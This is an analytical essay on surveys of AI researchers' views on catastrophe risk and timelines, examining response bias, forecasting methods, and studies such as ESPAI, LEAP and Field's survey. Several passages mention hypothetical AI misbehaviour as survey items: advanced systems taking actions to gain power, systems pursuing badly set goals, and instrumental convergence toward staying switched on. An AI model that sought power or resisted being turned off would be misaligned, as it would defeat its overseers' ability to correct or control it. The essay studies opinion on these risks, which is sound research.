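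The low response rate doesn't by itself show that the results are biased. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis by M. B. Hamilton, which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and an expected rate of about 10% for invitation lists as long as ESPAI's. ESPAI's rates are therefore ordinary for surveys of its size, but its results could still be biased.

### Constant and changing bias

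A bias in who responds does much less harm to a measure of change if it stays the same from year to year. Suppose 30% of the field would answer 10% or more, and these worried researchers are twice as likely as the others to take part. Then 6 of every 13 respondents will be worried, and the survey will show 46%. If neither the field's opinion nor the bias changes by the next year, the survey will show 46% again, which is 16 points too high but correctly indicates no change.

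Suppose that a year later the worried researchers are 2.4 times as likely to take part, but nobody in the field has changed their mind. The survey will show 51%, and the measured share will have risen by almost exactly as much as it did between 2023 and 2024.

The size of the necessary shift does not depend on the hypothetical 30%. For 46.5% to become 51% with no change of opinion, the response rate of worried researchers would have to rise by 20% relative to that of the unworried. If both groups had responded at 15% in 2023, rates of about 11% for the worried and 9% for the unworried in 2024 would be enough. Neither neutral invitations nor a comparison of men with women could rule out a difference this small.

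There are reasons to suspect that researchers who thought AI risk was a distraction were more likely to decline the survey. By December 2024 AI risk had become a public dispute that included the survey itself, which gave these researchers a new reason not to take part. Newspapers had widely reported the 2023 results, and the invitations linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could more easily guess what the new survey was about. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones.

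AI Impacts treats this as a hint that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents don't respond because of their opinions. It doubts that the true figure is so high, and thinks the effect on the results would be small anyway. That is fair for the level but not obviously true for the trend. If a tenth of the non-respondents in 2024 were boycotting the survey, their answers could have brought the share down from 51% to about 46%. This assumes that they would otherwise have responded at the same rate as everybody else and always given a figure below 10%. The whole rise would then vanish, provided that nobody was boycotting the survey in 2023. This estimate rests on the explanations of 12 people, so I would not put much weight on it.

 

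Response bias could also have raised the median if people with a strong interest in AI risk became more likely to take part. AI Impacts can check for this, because it asks respondents how much they have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, 10.3% called the subject a particular interest. Even if all of them had answered 10% or more, the group would have had to grow to about 18% of respondents to account for the rise. Growth that large should be easy to see in the 2024 answers, though it could also mean that more of the field had really become interested. A better test would look only at people who had hardly thought about the subject. If the share of them answering 10% or more also rose, greater participation by enthusiasts could not explain the rise.

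### The size of the change

Taken at face value, the share of researchers who put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more rose by about 4.5 points between October 2023 and December 2024, a net shift of roughly one researcher in 22. Given sampling error alone, the rise could be anywhere from 1 to 8 points, and a modest change in who chose to answer could mean there was no true rise at all. The doubling of the median is not further evidence of a rise, because many answers cluster at the same value and this small shift was enough to move the median to it.

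The true rise could also be larger than the measured one, if worried researchers had grown tired of surveys faster than their colleagues. But if the 2023 answers were representative and the share had really risen by 20 points, to 66.5%, worried researchers would have had to become about half as likely to respond as unworried ones within fourteen months for the survey to show only 51%. Nothing in the response data suggests a reversal like that, so a rise that large by the end of 2024 is much harder to believe than a small rise or none.

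## Concern, priorities and forecasts in the same surveys

The catastrophe questions are a small part of the ESPAI questionnaire. AI Impacts also asks when machines will match people at everything, how much society should prioritise safety research, which harms deserve concern, and what pace of progress would be best. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, researchers' answers about timing shifted a great deal in the same direction as Hinton's.

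| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Share who want more AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) and the earlier ones from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts originally published 2059 as the HLMI date for the 2022 round, and some accounts still use it. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that the date moved to 2060 after they made small changes to their code and better cleaned the same survey data.

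### Forecasts of human-level AI

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shortened only because six years had passed. By October 2023 the date had moved 13 years earlier, cutting the wait from about 37 years to 24, or by roughly a third. The midpoint of Hinton's range fell by about two-thirds in the same period, so the field moved in the same direction as he did, but about half as far in proportion. The comparison is loose, because HLMI is a demanding standard and Hinton did not tie his estimate to it. By December 2024 the field's expected wait was down to 18 years.

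AI Impacts asks a separate set of respondents about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecast date moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but more than half of that change reversed a 28-year delay between 2016 and 2022.

In every round, the forecast dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job have been between 56 and 104 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. AI Impacts does not know why, but Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons in their preprint. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about full automation follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name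 one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about particular jobs may make people more cautious. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asks only when machines could do the work.

Researchers have no single forecast for when human-level AI will arrive. The December 2024 survey gives 2042 or 2098, depending on the question.

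### How AI Impacts arrives at a date

AI Impacts asks only half of its respondents for years, so the HLMI date is not an average of years that respondents wrote down. That half estimates how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. In 2023 their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). The other half estimates the chance that HLMI will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%. Respondents who gave years thus put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 40 years away, even though AI Impacts had assigned them to the two groups at random.

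Each respondent has given three points on a curve that shows the chance of HLMI rising over time. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points. It then averages all the curves for each calendar year and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. Suppose the chance of HLMI by 2047 is 90%, 40% and 20% on three researchers' curves. The average is 50%, so the combined forecast is 2047, although two of the three researchers expect HLMI after that.

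Averaging the years directly would not give a useful figure, because a few people write enormous numbers. In 2023 the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points exactly. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that can, and this barely changed the combined dates. He also pooled the HLMI and full-automation answers and took the median of the curves instead of the mean, and these two changes mattered more. His combined forecast for 2023 gives a 50% chance by 2073. When he applied the original method to the two questions separately, he got 2047 for HLMI and 2110 for full automation (slightly earlier than the published 2116).

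Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the pooling and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, so the 2073 date is not a correction of 2047. But his work shows that a defensible choice of method can move the date by a quarter of a century, about twice the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Both forecasts of human-level performance moved earlier, and this shift is more reliable than either date because AI Impacts used the same method in both rounds. Among respondents who answered in years, Grace and colleagues found that neither shift was likely to be chance (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.0052 for full automation). Even for the half of the 2023 respondents who gave the later HLMI forecasts, the expected wait after curve-fitting was 34 years, shorter than the 37 years for all respondents in 2022. The venues added in 2023 also matter less for these forecasts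 than for the catastrophe questions.

Most of the movement was in the distant part of the forecast. The date by which HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving moved only from 2029 to 2027, so the number of people who expected HLMI almost immediately can't have grown much. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a Top 40 pop song, moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within a decade, which left less room for a large change. Their accounts of progress in their own areas also changed little. In 2023, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, compared with 56% in 2022.

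Respondents also still disagreed widely. On Adamczewski's pooled measure, a quarter of those surveyed in 2023 thought there was less than a 1% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter thought the chance was above 60%.

### Safety research

Most of the growth in support for safety research came before the famous researchers changed their minds. In 2016, 49% of respondents said society should prioritize safety research more than it currently did. The share was 68% in the summer of 2022 and 72% in December 2024, so 19 of the 23 points came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but sampling error can't explain the rise between those surveys, which was probably between 10 and 28 points. The two-point rise from 2022 to 2023 is well within the margin of error of about six points.

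The change may have come even earlier. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of the machine learning researchers in a 2019 survey wanted the field to give AI safety more priority. If the two surveys are comparable, all the growth up to 2022 had already happened by 2019, four years before Hinton resigned. They may not be, because the 2019 survey described safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, which hardly any engineer would oppose. AI Impacts asks more narrowly about research that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI rather than improve its capabilities.

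Both surveys measure whether people want more safety research than there is now, so the answers depend on how much there is at the time. A researcher who wanted twice as much in 2022 would stop asking for more once the amount had doubled. If safety research grew over these years, the nearly level shares since 2022 could hide a rise in the total amount researchers want. AI Impacts doesn't ask for an absolute amount, so its data can't show whether this happened.

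Researchers' views on the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people want, followed a similar course. AI Impacts shows respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A system that pursues its stated goal very effectively could destroy something that people value but forgot to mention. In October 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

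Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022. In both years, respondents rated the problem as more important, urgent and difficult than respondents had in 2016. The ESPAI results on safety therefore fit the hypothesis that opinion in the field shifted before its famous members changed their minds. Researchers came to see the problem as more serious during the years when Bengio, by his own account, understood Russell's argument but carried on as before.

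### Which harms worry researchers

In 2023 AI Impacts added a list of eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The table gives the share of respondents who answered "substantial" or "extreme".

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
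| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI system has badly set goals | — | 46% |

Portfolio gives a single range for three of the 2024 figures. It also reports 43% for a second scenario about dangerous AI. The AI Impacts list has two such scenarios, one in which a system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe and another in which systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions. Portfolio's short descriptions don't make clear which figure belongs to which scenario.

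For 2023, Grace and colleagues chart the answers on these two scenarios but don't give percentages in the text. They report in the preprint that more than half of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for only six of the eleven scenarios, and five of those six are the first five in the table. So at least one of the two scenarios about misaligned AI was at 50% or below. AI Impacts also notes that every scenario was at a third or higher. Concern about the scenario at 50% or below could therefore have risen or fallen by several points in 2024.

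Nearly twice as many researchers were seriously concerned about false information as about misaligned AI. They didn't necessarily think false information would do more harm. Respondents may worry about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the question does not separate the two. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, so respondents did not have to guess whether they would appear.

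None of the five concerns with figures for both years clearly grew between 2023 and 2024. Four or five of them fell by a few points, which could easily be chance. Over the same fourteen months, the answers to the extinction question rose slightly. If researchers had become more alarmed about AI in general, or if alarmed researchers had become more likely to answer the survey, the shares of researchers reporting these concerns should probably have risen too. That they didn't is weak evidence that the rise in extinction estimates is real. It is weak because the people who worry about extinction may not be the people who worry about deepfakes, and because more than 80% were already concerned about false information, which left little room for that share to grow.

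### How fast AI should advance

AI Impacts also asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected every project equally. In October 2023, seven months after the open letter calling for a pause, 39% preferred faster progress, 27% the current speed and 35% slower progress, with only 5% of all respondents choosing "much slower".

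By December 2024, 34% wanted faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. The share wanting "much slower" progress had grown to 9%, a rise that chance would seldom produce if at least 400 people answered in each round. But the total wanting slower progress hardly changed, though it could be as high as 37% because the published 2024 shares add up to only 97%. It seems that some of the people who wanted AI to slow down now wanted it to slow down a lot, while researchers as a whole remained about evenly divided.

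As with safety research, the reference point moves, so someone who was happy with the speed of 2023 might have answered "slower" in 2024 because AI had accelerated. This question is the ESPAI measure most directly related to the pause letter's demand, but AI Impacts first asked it in 2023, so nobody can tell whether the letter or the conversions affected the answers.

### Why earlier dates did not bring higher estimates of catastrophe

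Hinton and Bengio came to expect human-level AI sooner and became more afraid. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the field's forecast for human-level AI also became 13 years earlier, but its median estimates of the probability of catastrophe stayed the same.

Part of the contrast could come from how AI Impacts reports the two kinds of answer. The HLMI date is based on an average of many individual curves, so it can shift when opinions change slightly, while a median of round numbers often stays the same. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome is a fairer comparison, and it fell. Even if people who didn't finish the 2022 survey account for much of the fall, there is no sign of the increase one would expect if earlier dates had frightened researchers as they frightened Bengio.

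The wording of the questions offers a better explanation. Suppose, for simplicity, that only HLMI could cause a catastrophe and that any catastrophe would follow soon after its arrival. Then

P(catastrophe within 30 years) = P(HLMI within 30 years) × P(catastrophe if HLMI exists).

The outcome question assumes that HLMI exists, so respondents estimate only the last term, the chance of catastrophe given HLMI. Suppose a researcher puts that chance at 10% and raises the chance of HLMI within 30 years from 40% to 60%. Their chance of catastrophe within 30 years should rise from 4% to 6%, but their answer to the outcome question should stay at 10%. The general version of the extinction question has no deadline either, so an earlier date should matter mainly to people who had doubted that such machines would ever exist. Hinton's estimate for the BBC, in contrast, covered the next three decades,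 so it would naturally rise as he came to expect such machines sooner.

AI Impacts can't test this explanation for the crucial period, because it asked no catastrophe question with a time limit in 2022. It asked the 100-year version of the extinction question in both 2023 and 2024. If dates matter, answers to that version should have risen more than answers to the general one. The difference would probably be small, since 2047 and 2042 are both well within the next hundred years. Comparing the 2023 and 2024 answers about misaligned AI over the next thirty years would be a more sensitive test.

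The missing deadline can't be the whole explanation, though. If HLMI arrives sooner, researchers and governments have less time to make it safe, so the last term of the equation should rise too. Researchers who reasoned this way would have raised their answers to the outcome question. They would probably also have come to see work on Russell's problem today as more valuable than work on other problems, because less time was left to solve it. The 2023 answers show neither change.

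Many researchers may not believe that AI is more dangerous if it arrives earlier. The case for catastrophe usually depends on further steps after human-level performance. One such step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over research and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave the argument for this about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, the same figure as in 2016. Hinton's explanation of why human-level systems would quickly become superhuman had helped to persuade Bengio, but it had not changed the typical researcher's view by October 2023.

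Another step is that AI systems would try to gain power. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave less than even odds to only one of them, taking actions to attain power. AI Impacts had not asked this in 2022, so we know what respondents thought after the famous researchers changed their minds, but not whether opinion in the field had changed.

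In October 2023, 55% of respondents thought that concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The figure in 2022 was 59%, and chance could explain the difference. The question didn't specify whose concerns, so respondents may have been thinking of the general public rather than Hinton.

The anonymised 2023 answers would allow a more direct test of whether researchers who expect HLMI soon give higher estimates of catastrophe than those who expect it late. One comparison between groups suggests that they might. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, according to Grace and colleagues, and also gave higher answers to the extinction question. But the two groups could differ in many other ways. Even a strong correlation among individuals would not show that people become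 more worried when they shorten their forecasts.

Researchers may also have had opposing reasons to revise their estimates in 2023. Governments began to discuss regulation that year, so someone alarmed by GPT-4 might have been reassured by those discussions and ended up with the same estimate as before. No question in the survey separates these influences.

In the 2024 round, the HLMI date came forward by another five years, and this time the estimates of catastrophe rose a little. If earlier dates immediately made researchers more worried, those estimates should have risen more with the 13-year shift. Researchers might have accepted the earlier dates first and taken another year to conclude that they were dangerous, or the two changes might be unrelated.

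## What other surveys of AI researchers add

ESPAI doesn't follow the same people from one survey to the next, so it can't show whether the researchers who moved their forecasts to earlier dates also became more worried about catastrophe. In 2019, however, a separate team that included two people who had worked on the first ESPAI contacted that survey's respondents again.

### Returning to the respondents of 2016

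For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their original answers. In 2016 the combined forecast of those 49 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062. In 2019 that date was 2076, so their expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57. With only 49 people, a shift of that size could easily be chance. If it was real, these researchers were moving their forecasts later, the opposite of what Hinton did in 2023.

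The team also surveyed a fresh sample. It contacted all 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. Of these 524 responded, and 296 gave usable forecasts. Their combined date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the respondents of 2016. (The 2016 date of 2061 in the ESPAI series comes from a different way of combining the same answers.)

The two groups forecast different things, so this result doesn't establish that the field's opinion stood still. The fresh sample forecast when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The returning respondents got the original definition, which requires machines to do every task. The 90% standard is easier to meet and should produce an earlier date, so the fresh sample might also have given a date later than 2058 if it had answered the original question.

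Forecasts of particular achievements moved the other way. The new sample expected 13 of 18 milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. For example, the date for an AI system writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. So a researcher can be impressed by what AI systems will soon do without expecting human-level AI any earlier. Between 2022 and 2023 the pattern reversed, and the HLMI date moved much further than the dates for narrower tasks.

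Zhang and colleagues also asked a version of the outcome question in 2019, which 373 people answered. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 surveys. This difference may not reflect a change in concern, because most of the 2019 respondents were imagining the less demanding kind of HLMI, and 2% and 5% are neighbouring round numbers. The answers as a whole hardly differed between 2016 and 2019. On a scale where 1 is "on balance good" and 0 is "more or less neutral", the average outcome was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a gap that chance could explain. If concern did dip and then recover in the three years before ChatGPT, that would give some support to the hypothesis that the field moved before its famous members.

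Some of those 373 people had also taken part in 2016, so their answers might have shown whether individual researchers had changed their minds about catastrophe. But Zhang and colleagues combined the returning and new respondents in every analysis of this question.

### How individual changes cancel out

Suppose 100 researchers estimate the probability of catastrophe in two successive years. Each row of this invented example shows how researchers who gave the same answer in the first year answered in the second.

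| First year | 2% in the second year | 5% in the second year | 20% in the second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| 5% | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| 20% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 35 | 100 |

The median is 5% and the mean is 9.2% in both years, yet 40 of the 100 researchers changed their answers. Ten went from 2% to 20%, and ten went from 20% to 2%. A journalist could interview the first ten and report their changes of mind accurately, even though the group's overall opinion had not changed.

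In a panel, a researcher who has always wavered between 5% and 10% may appear to have changed their mind. A third round would help distinguish wavering from real changes of mind, which should mostly persist. Panels also lose some groups more than others. Among the 2016 respondents, 14% of those who returned in 2019 had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not return.

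No published panel of machine learning researchers appears to cover the spring of 2023. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came close to providing the first round of one. Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and tried to persuade each other. But the participants were a mixture of proven forecasters and specialists in several subjects. The follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scores their 2022 forecasts. It found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

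ESPAI may have surveyed some of the same people before and after the conversions. Some who answered in the summer of 2022 must have published again that year and received an invitation in October 2023. If half of the 738 respondents did, and 24% of those answered again (the rate at which the 2016 respondents came back), about 90 people took part both times. That is too few to show much about small changes, but if AI Impacts kept records that would let it match their answers, those answers would be the best available evidence on how many ordinary researchers changed their minds in those months.

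### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The much larger Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025, two years after Hinton left Google, and puts questions about AI to the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also recruited members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Machine learning researchers are only one part of the panel, which had 76 experts in computer science at its launch, 41 of them professors.

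The 2025 waves mostly supplied baselines. The survey first repeated a question from the opening wave between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers. The question uses the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale for the importance of technologies, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists divide 100% probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040, and the expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities.

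Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The averages changed little, but 26% of participants changed their forecasts by more than one level, with 15% raising them and 11% lowering them.

That resembles the invented table, in milder form. If estimates of catastrophe change as often as LEAP's forecasts did, the 4.5-point rise that ESPAI found for 2024 in the share of researchers answering 10% or more could be the net result of six or seven times that many changing their answers, some up and some down. This is only a guess, because the two surveys' questions have little in common and some of the changes in LEAP's forecasts must be ordinary inconsistency.

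Answers to the repeated question show that panelists came to expect a bigger effect from AI, but not whether they came to fear it more. Silver's scale measures the size of an effect, whether good or bad, and agriculture is near the top. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

LEAP at first avoided questions about risk. Murphy, a co-author of the panel's first report, explained in an online discussion that the organisation usually studies risk in separate projects, where it can bring in people who know a particular danger well, but promised some risk questions in later waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the resulting wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts and superforecasters thought that a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than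 not by 2050. Once the panel has answered the same questions again, analysts can count how many members became more worried and how many less. Because the panel meets monthly, they could also compare answers from just before and just after a famous researcher's announcement.

The wording of LEAP's questions needs care, because panelists answer several of them by predicting each other's opinions. According to the early report, experts gave a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 a 23% probability. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a critic pointed out that experts had instead predicted what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events, and that their average answer was 23%. An expert who was sure that progress would fall short of the scenario might still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree. The organisers corrected the report.

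LEAP's panelists may also have to revise their forecasts again soon. In April 2026 they predicted the longest software task that an AI model could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast among the panel's experts was 3.4 hours, and the best result at the time was 1.5 hours. Before the survey wave closed, the testing organisation METR reported a result of 3.1 hours.

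### What worries researchers most

The other surveys all questioned their respondents only once, and the largest, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), did not ask for probabilities. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a large preprint repository since 2020, and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, without offering payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, about halfway between the last two ESPAI rounds. The reported response rate of 7.6% is the share of invited people who started the survey. Of those, 5,318 finished, and the analysis uses 4,260 of them.

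This sample is broader than ESPAI's, since it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. In Scientific American, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that ESPAI left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers in that area were more likely to be invited to this survey.

Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which includes human extinction, came sixteenth with 3.4%.

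Sorting answers this finely keeps every category small. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0%, although a researcher who fears losing control of AI may well be thinking of catastrophe. If no answer belonged to both categories, together they had 7.4% and would have come fourth. Somebody who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus might have ended up under malicious use. (Merging other categories would raise them too, of course. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned at least one of four kinds of bad or careless use.)

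O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy. They object that asking researchers for a probability, as ESPAI does, treats them as having privileged access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. That is a good reason not to use ESPAI's medians as forecasts, but it doesn't show that the researchers who gave those answers were unconcerned. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a short account of the O'Donovan study, team member Karanam answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not". But respondents were asked for only one worry, so the results don't show how many would have ranked extinction second or fifth.

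### Giving catastrophe 10% and naming something else

The open question, which asks for one worry, can miss researchers who think AI might well destroy humanity. Suppose one researcher sees a 10% chance of that and a 95% chance that AI will fill the next election with convincing lies. This person might easily name the lies, which are nearly certain, already visible and partly the fault of colleagues. A second researcher, who sees only a 1% chance of extinction but thinks every other problem is manageable, names extinction. The question would count only the second as worried about existential risk, although the first thinks extinction is ten times as likely.

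Many researchers must put the chance of extinction at 10% or more but name something else as their greatest worry. In December 2024, 51% of ESPAI respondents answered 10% or more to the extinction question. If the people who answered the open question about their greatest worry that summer held similar views, at most one in 15 of those who would have said 10% or more named existential risk.

This is odd if people worry in proportion to expected harm. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, and even a 1% chance means 80 million. Misinformation could not plausibly do that much harm. Either most researchers don't rank their worries by expected harm, or they don't believe the 10% figure firmly enough to act on it.

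*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on a forum for people interested in doing good effectively, makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. It observes that machine learning researchers who discuss human-level AI in public do not sound as if half of them see at least a 10% chance that their work will end in catastrophe. A reader replied that the post was treating survey answers as considered judgements that took everything into account. A researcher might answer 10% after following an argument to its conclusion while filling in a questionnaire, but still distrust such arguments in general, which surveys do not record.

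In an online poll from October 2026, the technology site Cybernews put both kinds of question to 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report of the results, does not explain how Cybernews found the researchers. Asked for the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20.4% chose AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend. Yet 63.7% thought it very or somewhat plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Many must therefore have considered this danger plausible but chosen a different risk as the biggest.

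Researchers can also be worried and hopeful at once. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Bao and others, which grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, rated both as high, and only 9.5% were sceptics. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own 2024 survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Someone could think so and still see a 10% chance of catastrophe, if they expected the other 90% to go very well. They could also want precautions. According to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the same survey, researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

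The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found a similar combination of views in its 2025 survey of 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. Pew asked them how positive they felt about AI's effect on various parts of society, and who should govern AI. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

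### Specialists, academics and company researchers

Single surveys are better at showing how groups within the field differ. The people who most expect catastrophe are those who study it professionally. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of risks to humanity's survival, let the organisers publish their estimates of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among the researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2023.

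The 25% is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, since people who thought the risk negligible were unlikely to be at the meeting. The wording also matters, because ESPAI asks about disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction, while the summit's question doesn't compare disempowerment with extinction. One attendee put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and added that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad.

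Even in this survey, respondents' priorities diverged from their estimates of probability. Asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less of their resources into various problems, 43 of the 59 wanted more for the danger that people would use AI to seize power. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI systems themselves taking over. They may still have thought this second danger serious, because a person can believe that a problem is grave and that enough colleagues already work on it.

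Summit attendees who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), and with 59 people it could just about be due to chance.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) suggests that so many other researchers disagree with the specialists because they have not encountered the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, and the rest were about 100 doctoral students and some safety researchers from a fellowship programme he had joined. Participants rated their familiarity with several concepts and their agreement with nine statements, such as that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". He did not ask them for a probability of catastrophe.

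One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. Hinton had made this argument about control in 2023. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks were overstated. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI system, compared with 41% of the rest.

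These differences in the sample only weakly support the explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The sample also included a handful of safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than the other groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A few such people could account for much of such a small correlation. Repeating the calculation without them would show whether familiarity makes any difference among the other researchers.

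A researcher who becomes frightened of AI will probably start reading about it, so the concern may come before the reading. Field tested whether reading changes opinions by giving each participant one of four texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary magazine article about AI. Opinions barely moved, whichever text people read. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 for each text, so he could have missed a modest effect, but the result doesn't support the view that sceptics only need to hear the case. Bengio had understood Russell's argument for years before it troubled him. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, observe that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions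 about timing and risk.

Field's survey also shows how much the wording of a question matters. In it, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They could reasonably think that a real danger deserves attention and that the people best known for warning about it exaggerate it. Quoting only one of the figures could make the respondents seem to side with Hinton or against him.

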